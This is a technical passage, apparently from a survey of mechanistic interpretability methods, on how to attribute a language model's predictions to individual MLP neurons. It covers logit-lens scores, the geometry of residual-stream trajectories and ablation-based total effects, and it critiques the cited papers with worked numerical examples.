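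The choice of normalisation affects the results. Suppose the raw dot products of a state with four unembedding vectors are (1, 2, 3, 4), and a neuron adds (3, 1, 1, 1) to them. Without normalisation, the first token's log probability rises by 1.81. With all the dot products divided by a fixed final scale of 5, it rises by only 0.31. One can also recompute the scale for each state, but early states tend to be short, so dividing by their own small scale produces much more confident predictions than dividing by the final one.

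### The ten-neuron comparison

Yu and Ananiadou tested eight scores on factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept only sentences for which the model ranked the correct token among its top ten predictions and above all other answers of the same kind. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

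For each sentence and each score, they set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero and ran the model again. If the score is good, removing these neurons should lower the correct token's probability and rank. The table gives the token's average probability and its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by its rank.

| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT2-large: probability | GPT2-large: MRR | Llama-7B: probability | Llama-7B: MRR |
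|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 0.361 | 21.5% | 0.551 |
| Log-probability increase | 3.4% | 0.201 | 9.2% | 0.312 |
| Log probability from the write alone | 3.6% | 0.214 | 10.8% | 0.339 |
| Probability increase | 3.7% | 0.219 | 10.0% | 0.345 |
| Activation size ÷ token's rank | 4.0% | 0.232 | 13.0% | 0.389 |
| 1 ÷ token's rank | 5.8% | 0.306 | 18.1% | 0.493 |
| Norm of output vector | 7.1% | 0.363 | 21.3% | 0.549 |
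| Activation size × norm | 8.1% | 0.394 | 22.6% | 0.523 |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 0.439 | 22.9% | 0.529 |

(The token's rank is its position among all tokens when one multiplies the neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix.)

The log-probability increase did best in both models and also produced the largest fall in the correct token's log probability, from −2.24 to −3.91 in Llama-7B. A drop from 21.5% to 9.2% is large for removing only ten of 352,256 neurons. Removing the ten neurons with the longest output vectors changed almost nothing. This is an informal control, because the weights fix these lengths, so the score picks the same ten neurons for every sentence. Removing the most active neurons raised the correct token's average probability, which is consistent with many of them promoting rival tokens.

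The margin over the next-best scores is much smaller. In Llama-7B, the drop was 12.3 percentage points for the log-probability increase, 11.5 for the raw probability increase and 10.7 for the score closest to direct logit attribution. The published table has no error bars. The experiment clearly shows that it matters whether a score accounts for the neuron's write favouring the correct token, but it is weaker evidence that the prediction has to be read layer by layer.

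Yu and Ananiadou compared only scores that need a single run of the model, and they leave comparison with gradient-based and causal methods to future work. The experiment also tests only which neurons rank in the top ten, so it doesn't show that a neuron with twice the score has twice the effect.

### Where the chosen neurons lie

In Llama-7B, which has layers 0 to 31, the neurons selected by log-probability increase came from layers 17 to 31. Those selected by the score closest to direct logit attribution came from the same range, while those selected by raw probability came only from layers 23 to 31, as expected from Yu's argument. Results for GPT2-large were similar.

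Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the neurons contributing directly to factual predictions are in deep layers. This is partly a consequence of their score, which, like the direct score, excludes a neuron's effects through later layers. Removing the query neurons they identified, many of which are in shallow layers, also strongly affected the answers.

The value neurons differ a lot from sentence to sentence. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found 13 neurons that ranked among the top 300 in more than half of the sentences about languages, and 95 that did so for months. A high score also doesn't mean that a neuron represents only the answer. For the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", they identified a value neuron in layer 22 whose top tokens include "basketball" and "hockey" but also "Jazz" and "rock".

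### Later work with the score

GPT2-large and Llama-7B are small and old by current standards. Several later papers adopted the score without testing it against alternatives. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) extended it to mixture-of-experts models by including the routing weights, and *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) used this version to compare such models with ordinary ones. *Neural Incompatibility* (2025) used the score in a study of transferring knowledge between models of different sizes and described it as a logit lens measurement.

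Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, did compare methods, again on GPT2-large. They looked for neurons related to a concept, such as hate speech, and scored each one by how much removing it changed the log probabilities of a list of related words. Their formula includes the final normalisation. They report that their score did better than most of the methods they compared it with. However, their hate-speech test removed ten neurons and measured the effect on only ten sentences, which is too few to rank the scores with any confidence.

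Results from a newer model give more reason to doubt that important neurons are mostly in deep layers. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B with a gradient-based score that also counts a neuron's influence through later layers. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer, which guaranteed that some candidates would be early neurons, but they then checked the candidates by ablation. One group of six neurons, spread over layers 2 to 14, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the model's top token had an average probability of 0.57, and zeroing these six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average. Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

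This is a grammatical behaviour, not a trivia fact, so it doesn't contradict the results on Llama-7B. But it shows that searching only deep layers can miss very important neurons. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, but removing several together could substantially disrupt the prediction. Shilov and colleagues describe this pattern as redundant voting. In such cases, scores for single neurons can't simply be added up.

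### The order problem

Even without redundancy in later layers, log-probability scores aren't generally additive. In the example with the logits (1, 2, 3, 4), suppose two neurons in different layers both write (3, 1, 1, 1), nothing else changes, and the first token is the correct answer.

| State | Logits | Probability of first token | Log probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either write | (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.03 | −3.44 | |
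| After one write | (4, 3, 4, 5) | 0.20 | −1.63 | 1.81 |
| After both writes | (7, 4, 5, 6) | 0.64 | −0.44 | 1.19 |

The neuron in the earlier layer gets a score of 1.81 and the one in the later layer 1.19, although they write the same thing. Raw probability has the opposite bias, giving the earlier neuron 0.16 and the later one 0.45. The direct score is the same for both, because each write raises the logit difference between the first token and any rival by 2.

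The gain falls from 1.81 to 1.19 because log probability under softmax is a concave function of the logits. When the same write is added repeatedly, each addition therefore gains at most as much as the previous one. This also explains the flattening that Yu and Ananiadou saw along their straight line, at least if they read the states without renormalising each one. The effect is weak when the logits are small. With a fixed scale of 5, for example, the two gains are 0.31 and 0.29.

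Suppose the two neurons belong to the same MLP. They have no order, and the score measures both from the state before the MLP. Each gets 1.81, for a sum of 3.63 (computed before rounding), while their joint effect is only 3.00. Kavuri and colleagues instead compare the MLP's full output with the output minus one neuron. This method gives each neuron 1.19, and the sum of 2.37 is less than the joint effect. Averaging over both possible orders gives each neuron 1.50 and the correct total. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, but 11,008 neurons have too many possible orders to compute it exactly.

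Neurons' separate scores can also be far smaller than their joint effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 0 and two rivals have logits of 5. One neuron lowers the first rival's logit to 0, and another does the same to the second. Either change alone raises the correct token's log probability by only 0.68, because the other rival still has a logit of 5. Together they raise it by 4.60. A score that measures each neuron from the same starting point would make both look unimportant.

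In Yu's earlier work on a 16-layer model, joint scores rose steadily with the sums of separate scores. Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score that is approximately additive, and *ACE* (2025), a method for editing a model's knowledge, states that the score has this property. But the joint score can rise with the sum without equalling it. Yu and Ananiadou's Llama-7B results allow a rough check, because they give MLP scores both for whole sublayers and for all neurons separately. For languages, the sublayers add up to 1.74 and the neurons to 2.5, which is 44% more. The neuron total is 16% to 24% higher than the sublayer total for capitals, countries, colours and numbers, and 8% lower for months.

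These totals are modest because large positive and negative sums nearly cancel. For languages, all neurons with positive scores sum to 77.4, so those with negative scores must sum to about −74.9. The top 100 neurons sum to 6.4, more than twice the total for all neurons. Yu and Ananiadou call these two sums similar, but the other neurons also contribute to the prediction. Their scores add up to about −3.9, and many are sizeable individually.

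### Scores of whole sublayers

For whole sublayers, the scores add up exactly. Let $x_0$ be the embedding at the last position, and $x_1, \dots, x_K$ the states after each sublayer. The score of sublayer $k$ is the log probability read from $x_k$ minus the one read from $x_{k-1}$, and

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\log p(w\mid x_k)-\log p(w\mid x_{k-1})\big] = \log p(w\mid x_K)-\log p(w\mid x_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate log probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and last terms. In the example with two equal writes in different layers, the gains of 1.81 and 1.19 add up to the total rise from −3.44 to −0.44. If the reading includes the final normalisation, the last term is the model's actual log probability for the token.

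The total is correct even where the logit lens fails, but the division among the sublayers may be wrong. If the lens underestimates the log probability after sublayer 10 by 2, sublayer 10 gets 2 points too little credit and sublayer 11 gets 2 too much. The division also still depends on order, although for sublayers the architecture fixes the order.

A tuned lens reduces such reading errors, but it has a different translator for each layer. If one reads the states before and after a layer with their own translators, the layer scores still telescope, but a layer that writes nothing can get a nonzero score because the translator changes. Using one translator for both states correctly gives that layer a score of 0, but the intermediate terms then no longer cancel when the layer scores are summed.

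## The shape of the trajectory and a neuron's share in each step

A layer-by-layer score describes each state by the tokens it favours. One can also measure the shape of the path through those states without decoding them, using the length of its steps, how sharply it turns, and how similar neighbouring states are. Every MLP step is a sum of neuron writes, so one can calculate how much of the step each neuron accounts for.

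### Measuring the path

With $x_k$ for the state after sublayer $k$, the step is $d_k = x_k - x_{k-1}$. The usual measures are the length of the step, the angle by which the path turns before the next step, and the cosine similarity of neighbouring states:

$$\lVert d_k\rVert,\qquad \theta_k=\arccos\frac{d_k\cdot d_{k+1}}{\lVert d_k\rVert\,\lVert d_{k+1}\rVert},\qquad c_k=\frac{x_{k-1}\cdot x_k}{\lVert x_{k-1}\rVert\,\lVert x_k\rVert}.$$

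The turning angle $\theta_k$ measures curvature and depends only on the steps. Cosine similarity between states also depends on the path's position relative to the origin. For example, adding the step (3, 4) to the state (6, 8) leaves the state's direction unchanged, but adding it to (4, −3) turns the direction by 45 degrees.

The measured length and turning of a path depend on how one records it. Suppose an attention sublayer makes the step (3, 4) and the next MLP makes (3, −4). The path has a length of 10 and turns by 106 degrees. Recording states only after whole layers reduces it to a single straight step of length 6. Plotting only the first coordinate gives the same straight line. Researchers often draw trajectories in two dimensions, using the first two principal components (the two directions in which the states vary most), and these plots can hide turns in the same way.

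Averaging over tokens can hide turns too. If one token's state moves by (1, 1) and then (1, −1), and another's by (1, −1) and then (1, 1), both paths turn by 90 degrees, but their average moves straight ahead. The choice of metric also affects the measured shape. Trained models tend to have a few coordinates with extreme values, and these can dominate Euclidean length because it weights all coordinates equally.

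### Why neighbouring states are similar

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the trajectory of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, taking one state before each of the 64 sublayers. For each of the 4,096 residual coordinates, which they call units, they computed the correlation across passages between its values in neighbouring states. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this continuity as unexpected because residual coordinates are not a privileged basis.

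However, each state is the previous state plus a step, so neighbours will resemble each other unless the steps are very large. If a coordinate's step varies independently of its current value, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},$$

where $r$ is the standard deviation of the step divided by that of the current value. With $r = 0.75$, the correlation is already 0.8. In a random walk with steps of equal size, the correlation between neighbouring positions is 0.71 after one step, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after sixty. High correlations that rise with depth are therefore what one would see if the sublayers added completely unrelated steps. The calculation is the same along any axis, so the lack of a privileged basis is no reason to expect less continuity.

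Fernando and Guitchounts report no control for the correlations. They shuffled the order of the layers only to check a different result, the number of rotations in a plot of each coordinate's value against its rate of change from layer to layer. They counted 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero after shuffling. But any value that repeatedly rises and falls will trace loops in such a plot, because the plotted point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. A random walk would have been a more demanding comparison.

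Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, ran a more informative control, though it measured cosine similarity. They gave 150 short prompts to GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged the states over tokens and compared whole layers. In GPT-2, the similarity of neighbouring states was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. In untrained networks with random weights, it was above 0.92 throughout. High similarity therefore doesn't require training, and training made neighbouring layers less alike. Part of the gap may arise because the initial random weights are small, which makes the steps short.

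The numbers need confirmation. According to a figure caption in the paper, one of its other results comes from "mock data", and the control used different models and a different measure from the Llama correlations. Still, the control agrees with the arithmetic, and both suggest that continuity by itself is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

Fernando and Guitchounts also measured mutual information, which captures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. It fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose, and they suggest that the model replaces nonlinear relationships with linear ones. If the values followed a normal distribution, mutual information would be $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which rises from 0.51 to 1.16 as the correlation goes from 0.8 to 0.95, so it could not fall while the correlations rose. Their values may not be normally distributed, but a simpler possible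 explanation is an error in the calculation. Their published formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the size of the grid cells. If their code does the same, the result would fall merely because the values spread out with depth.

### Acceleration and attraction

In the same experiment, step length stayed roughly constant in the early layers and grew most steeply in the last third of the network. MLP steps were consistently longer than attention steps. Fernando and Guitchounts call the growth in step length acceleration, but the states grow too, and the cosine similarity of neighbouring states rose with depth, so the later steps turned the state less. For example, a step at right angles to the state turns it by 27 degrees if the step has length 1 and the state has length 2, but by only 6 degrees if the lengths are 5 and 50. Every sublayer normalises the state before using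 it, so the change in direction is arguably more important than the length of the step.

They also tested whether the trajectory behaves like an attractor, a path to which a system returns after a disturbance. They laid a grid over the plane of the first two principal components, moved the state of a single prompt to points on this grid, and let the remaining layers run. When they did this at layer 7, 15 or 23, the path in the plane came back fairly close to the original. At layer 0 it often ended far away, and at layer 31 the effect was even more drastic. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the dynamics are attractor-like in the lower layers, unless "lower" excludes layer 0.

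The experiment doesn't establish attraction in the middle layers either. Each moved state was rebuilt from two components, which discards almost everything that distinguished it from other states, so the disturbance was much larger than the plot suggests. Growing steps can also make a disturbance look smaller than it is. If one moves a state by 5 and the later sublayers add the same steps as before, the final state is still off by 5, which looks minor once the path has covered a distance of 50. Measuring how much of the displacement the network removes would require a comparison with the later steps held fixed.

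Pandey and colleagues present different evidence for attraction. For each layer, they took the average distance between prompts from different categories, such as animals and vehicles, and subtracted the average distance between prompts from the same category. This difference peaked at 0.41 to 0.58 in the middle-to-late layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 when they assigned the categories at random. The states therefore come to reflect the categories. But the difference would also rise if the categories moved apart while each stayed equally spread out, so it doesn't show that related prompts are drawn to a common point.

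Their most ambitious suggestion is that curvature tracks the complexity of the computation. The average turning angle was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for minor variations in wording. The difference shrank to less than 0.05 in untrained networks, so it depends on training. However, each type of prompt had only 30 examples, and the types differ in length and form as well as difficulty. An angle of 0.3 radians is about 17 degrees, which would mean that the averaged state moves almost straight ahead. Since averaging can straighten a path, these angles may not describe any single token.

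### Three phases of next-token prediction

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tracked the directions from which a tuned lens reads the prediction, rather than the states themselves. They wrote each layer's lens matrix as the identity plus a correction $A_\ell$, then found the input directions to which $A_\ell$ responds most strongly. These directions span what they call the predictive readout subspace. They measured how well the subspaces of neighbouring layers align, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical).

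The alignment rose, stayed nearly level and then fell. Lombardo and colleagues use the two bends in this curve to divide the network into three phases, which take up on average 20%, 59% and 21% of its depth. Deeper models have more layers in the middle phase but barely more in the first and last. They interpret the first phase as producing candidate tokens, the middle one as raising one candidate above the others, and the last as writing that candidate in a form the unembedding matrix can decode. Results from the two kinds of lens are consistent with this interpretation. In the middle phase, the trained lens ranked the model's eventual choice first in up to about 56% of cases, while the logit lens did so in only 3% to 10%. In the last phase, the logit lens's figure rose to between 30% and 50%.

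The steps were nearly orthogonal to the state throughout, as is common in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. The phases differed more in step length. In the last phase, steps grew up to tenfold, and MLP steps were longer than attention steps in both families. MLP and attention steps were closer in length in the middle phase.

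There are three phases partly because the method searches for one bend in each half of the network, which always produces three. Simple curves with a single peak fit the alignment well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for most models, but the accuracy of the trained lens rises smoothly across the supposed boundaries. A lens only needs to correct what is not yet in its final form. Near the end of the network there is little left to correct, so the strongest directions of $A_\ell$ may become less well defined, which could contribute to the falling alignment. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation rests on correlations and that they did not intervene in the models.

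### Motion without location

The same step can have different effects depending on where it starts. Suppose a later neuron activates only if the state's first coordinate exceeds 5. From (0, 0), the step (3, 4) leads to (3, 4), and the neuron stays inactive. From (4, 0), the same step leads to (7, 4), and the neuron activates.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests classifiers that pick the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. One classifier, taken from earlier work, uses the change from layer to layer at every token. It chose correctly on 62.2% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A linear classifier that uses the state at a single layer reached 69.0%. Combining the layer-to-layer changes with two descriptions of the state brought accuracy to 74.2%. One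 description records which of 128 learned regions the state falls into, and the other records its direction, but not its length, at six layers.

The changes have some value on their own. When the classifiers were trained on one of six question sets and tested on others, the changes gave better results than the single state for five of the six training sets. This is probably because subtracting neighbouring states removes much of the information about the answer's wording, which a classifier can otherwise use as a shortcut. Adding the restricted descriptions improved accuracy on the unfamiliar sets by a further 7 to 12 percentage points.

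The paper concludes that motion does not fully determine the computation. However, the changes leave out only the starting point, since adding them up gives every state relative to it. A sufficiently good classifier could do this sum, so the experiment tests how much a trained classifier extracts in practice. Making the classifier that reads changes four times as wide did not close the gap. All of these results measure how well an outside classifier can recognise correct answers, and they do not identify the neurons that produced those answers.

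### A neuron's share in a step

Step length doesn't divide among neurons in an obvious way. Suppose three neurons write (3, 0), (0, 6) and (0, −2). The second and third writes partly cancel, and all three add up to the step (3, 4). That step has length 5, but the lengths of the three writes add up to 11.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, solve this by projecting each write on the direction of the whole step. For an MLP step $m$ and a neuron with activation $n_i$, the neuron's share is

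$$e_i = n_i\,w_{\text{out},i}\cdot\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert},\qquad \sum_i e_i=\frac{m\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert}=\lVert m\rVert .$$

The shares add up to the length of the step because the writes add up to the step. The parts of the writes perpendicular to the step sum to zero, and the projection removes them. In the example, the direction of the step is (0.6, 0.8), so the shares are 1.8, 4.8 and −1.6, which sum to 5. The third neuron's share is negative because its write has a component opposite to the step.

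A neuron's share is also the rate at which the step's length changes as the neuron's contribution is scaled. Scaling up the first neuron by 1% lengthens the step by about 0.018. Removing it altogether leaves the step (0, 4), which is shorter by 1, although the neuron's share was 1.8. Removing the second neuron instead leaves (3, −2), which is shorter by 1.39, although its share was 4.8. The distance the step covers in its original direction does fall by exactly 4.8, but its length falls by less because the new step points in a different direction.

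None of this involves the output. Suppose the output token's logit depends only on the first coordinate, so its unembedding vector is (1, 0), and ignore the final normalisation.

| Write | Share in the step | Step length lost on removal | Direct contribution to the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.8 | 1.00 | 3 |
| (0, 6) | 4.8 | 1.39 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | −1.6 | −1.71 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 0.69 | 3 |

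The first neuron made the entire contribution to this token, but it ranks second by share. The second neuron has by far the largest share and contributed nothing. A neuron's share in the motion therefore doesn't measure its contribution to the output. The share would also be the same for any output token.

Wang and colleagues chose the local direction because, they argue, an early neuron may build or move information that doesn't yet resemble the final answer. A projection on an output direction would then give that neuron no credit. Later layers may also erase what such a projection credits, as happens in a four-layer model they cite. These are fair objections to direct scores, but the share doesn't solve either problem, because it measures a neuron's part in a step and not whether later layers use or erase that step.

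They also object that output directions favour late layers, but their own scores do too, because the shares in a step add up to its length and late steps are longer. They therefore rank neurons separately within each layer. Dividing each share by the length of the step would also make layers comparable. The shares in the example would then be 0.36, 0.96 and −0.32, but a neuron in a tiny step could score as highly as one in a very large step.

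### From single steps to a domain

RACE is designed to find neurons that matter for a whole domain, such as programming. It computes each neuron's share at every token the model generates while solving a set of problems. It then ranks neurons by a cautious lower bound on their average share, which should place erratic neurons below steady ones.

Using the lower bound instead of the average has little effect when there are many tokens. With the programming set's 98,560 observations per neuron, the lower bound is only about 0.5% of the neuron's standard deviation below the average, because a large sample gives a precise estimate of the average even when individual values vary widely. A neuron that is active on only a few tokens could still rank highly. Shares at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated.

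To test the ranking, Wang and colleagues zeroed the top five MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B. They chose the neurons using MBPP+, a set of Python problems, and also tested the model on HumanEval+, a second programming set, and on mathematics. The table shows accuracy in percent. Gradient × activation, a common attribution method, multiplies each activation by the output's sensitivity to it.

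| Score used to choose neurons | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 82.3 | 83.5 | 94.4 |
| RACE | 74.3 | 0.0 | 92.8 |
| Plain average of the shares | 75.1 | 0.0 | 89.9 |
| Average size of activation | 81.8 | 3.7 | 93.4 |
| RACE for negative shares | 75.1 | 85.4 | 91.8 |
| Gradient × activation | 10.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

Removing the neurons that RACE chose had a large effect on one programming set and little effect on mathematics, whereas removing those chosen by gradient × activation badly damaged the model in general. The other rows make this result harder to interpret. Removing neurons chosen by activation alone, ignoring the direction of the step, reduced accuracy on HumanEval+ almost as much as removing RACE's neurons. On the problems that RACE used to choose its neurons, removing those that consistently opposed the step reduced accuracy about as much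 as removing those with the largest positive shares. Accuracy fell to exactly zero on one programming set but by only eight points on the other, which could mean that the model stopped giving answers in the expected format. For attention neurons, AttnLRP, a more elaborate gradient-based method, was more selective than RACE.

Wang and colleagues got clearer results when they excluded neurons that also scored highly on ordinary Wikipedia text. After they removed the top 1% of MLP neurons chosen on MATH-500, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 129% on mathematics problems, 25% on programming problems and 3% on Wikipedia. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the same procedure lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.4% to 56.8%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only two points. Choosing neurons by activation, with the same exclusion, again had an effect that was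 not much smaller, lowering MATH-500 accuracy to 63.9%.

The choice of token positions made a large difference. Wang and colleagues used the Wikipedia filter and removed the top 1% of MLP neurons chosen for programming. Accuracy on MBPP+ fell to 3.2% when they chose the neurons by their shares at all generated tokens, but only to 70.4% when they used just the first generated token of each answer. The model may do different things at different tokens, and using one token per answer also leaves far fewer observations.

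The main practical advantage of shares is that they take less computation. In a profiling test on Qwen3-4B, calculating them added 0.63 times the computation of running the model, compared with about 144 times for the two gradient-based methods.

### Proximity and information flow routes

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive program that also ranks neurons by how much they contribute to a sum. It uses information flow routes, a method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita that treats the states at all token positions as points in a graph and the attention and MLP sublayers as connections between them. The method works backwards from the final state and keeps only the connections that account for a large enough part of each state. A user can then click on an MLP sublayer in the remaining graph to see its top contributing neurons and the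 tokens each one promotes or suppresses.

Information flow routes measure the importance of a part by its proximity to the sum. For a part $v$ of a sum $y$, this is

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-v\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. It asks how much shorter the sum becomes without the part, and counts parts that make the sum shorter as zero. Dividing by the total over all parts turns the results into fractions. The full method compares parts with the whole state, including what was already in the stream, but the step (3, 4) is enough to illustrate the calculation. Its length by this measure is 7. Without (3, 0) the length is 4, and without (0, 6) it is 5, so the proximities are 3 and 2. Removing (0, −2) makes the step longer, so the third neuron gets 0. The fractions are 60%, 40% and 0%.

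The first neuron ranks first here only because of the coordinate axes. If we rotate the residual stream by 45 degrees, the first neuron's proximity drops to 0 and the second gets all the credit. With Euclidean length, the proximities are 1 and 1.39 in any rotation, so the second neuron ranks first. RACE's shares are also unaffected by rotation. A ranking that depends on the residual axes is hard to justify, since the architecture gives them no special meaning.

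Setting negative values to zero also breaks conservation. The remaining fractions add up to 100%, but they no longer show that one neuron's write opposed the others. If two neurons wrote (0, 100) and (0, −100), their writes would cancel, yet the first could still appear as an important contributor in a larger sum.

The backward search connects the ranking to the prediction by dropping sublayers that contribute little to the states on the way to the output. But for a given prompt, it finds the same routes into the final state whether one wants to explain "has" or "have". Tufanov and colleagues give speed as a major benefit, reporting that the method is about 100 times faster than typical methods that replace activations and rerun the model. In their paper, they describe the tool and its uses but don't test whether removing the neurons the tool lists changes the prediction.

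### Motion towards a target

Multiplying each neuron's share by the cosine between the step and the target direction mixes up the neurons' contributions to the output, because it projects first onto the step and then onto the target. In the example, the cosine is 0.6, and the three results are 1.08, 2.88 and −0.96. They correctly add up to 3, the step's total contribution to the token, but the second neuron gets most of the credit for a coordinate it never wrote to.

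Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *SemRF*, project each change directly on the target instead. They choose a set of anchors, for example some tokens, and describe every state $x_\ell$ by a vector $z_\ell$ that holds its evidence for each anchor, such as its logits. If $e_y$ is a unit vector for the target token, or for a contrast between two tokens, the signed target-direction contribution of layer $\ell$ is

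$$a_\ell=(z_{\ell+1}-z_\ell)\cdot e_y,\qquad \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}a_\ell=(z_L-z_0)\cdot e_y .$$

The sum telescopes, as it does for the log-probability scores of whole sublayers. The contributions can be negative, and negative values show where the path moves away from the target.

Suppose the path takes the steps (3, 4), (−1, 0) and (2, 0), where the first coordinate is evidence for the target. The steps contribute 3, −1 and 2, for a total of 4. Gu and colleagues define backtracking as the total movement away from the target, which is 1 here. They define motion energy as the sum of the squared step lengths, which is 30 here, compared with about 10.7 for three equal steps along a straight line to the same endpoint. The endpoints alone would not reveal this detour, though Gu and colleagues caution that a detour isn't necessarily superfluous.

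They define these contributions for layers, not for neurons. With a linear readout, one can divide them among neurons, because each neuron's write produces its own change in $z$. The three neurons in the original example would then get 3, 0 and 0. This identifies the right neuron, but each share is just the neuron's direct contribution, computed with a fixed readout and no final normalisation. The trajectory adds information about the state's path before and after the neuron's write, such as whether the write moved the state towards the target before a later layer moved it back.

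The approach also depends on the choice of anchors. Gu and colleagues prove that the coordinates are reliable if the readout recovers the anchors accurately and the anchors capture most of each state. If the only anchor in the example is (1, 0), it misses the (0, 4) part of the state (3, 4), which is 80% of the state's length. A few tokens would probably miss most of a state with thousands of dimensions, so one would have to use many anchors or accept weaker guarantees. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it is unclear how often the states of a real language model meet these conditions.

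Like the direct score, a neuron's contribution to each step leaves out any movement the neuron causes by activating a later one.

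## The total effect of a neuron, by ablation and by gradient

Direct scores leave out everything that a neuron causes in later layers. Ablation includes these effects, and the change it causes in the output is the neuron's total effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take the definition from causal inference. Apart from the order of subtraction, it is

$$\text{TE} = Y(x) - Y\big(x \mid \text{do}(n = n')\big).$$

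Here $Y$ is the quantity to explain, such as a logit difference, and $x$ is the prompt. The expression $\text{do}(n=n')$ means overwriting the activation $n$ with $n'$ and then computing every later component as usual.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 directly to the logit difference. A later neuron adds the amount by which the first neuron's activation exceeds 2, or nothing if the activation is below 2. Ignoring normalisation, the logit difference is 0.5 × 4 + (4 − 2) = 4. Setting the first neuron to zero reduces the logit difference to 0, so the first neuron's total effect is 4. Its direct effect, with the later neuron held fixed, is 2.

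### Zero, average or another prompt

The result depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another prompt. If that prompt differs from the original in one chosen respect, such as having a singular subject instead of a plural one, the replacement is counterfactual. Suppose the neuron in the example has an activation of 3 on average and 1 on the counterfactual prompt.

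| Replacement | New activation | New logit difference | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

All three totals are correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation measures the contribution of the neuron's whole write, while mean ablation measures only the part that is unusual for this prompt. Counterfactual ablation measures the neuron's contribution to the difference in output between two prompts. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every input can have a large effect under zero ablation but has none under the other two.

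Ablation can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models may behave erratically in such states, because the states did not occur in training. They say zero ablation changes the length of the residual stream the most, and suggest avoiding it or freezing the normalisation during the test. Averages can be unnatural too. A neuron that is at 6 for singular subjects and at 0 for plural ones has an average of 3, a value it may never take on real text. Resampling uses only values that occur on real text, but the result depends on the prompt they come from. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found large differences between them, so a single replacement is not enough for a reliable estimate.

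Testing neurons one at a time is also slow. A ten-token prompt in Llama-7B has about 3.5 million neuron activations, and testing them all would take almost ten hours at 100 runs per second. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares activation patching, which replaces activations and reruns the model, with its own method, which needs only one forward and one backward pass. On a dataset of questions about long passages, patching took 5,371 seconds and the paper's method took 129.

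### Self-repair

Later components may make up for the removal of an earlier one, so the output changes less than the removed component's own contribution would suggest. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time. They compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement.

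In one example, replacing attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of attention layer 20. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers also responded. They often lowered the top-ranked token's logit in the intact model, but lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was replaced. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

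Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head was ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head made the correct token more likely. On average, the final normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treated this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap the individual percentages between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

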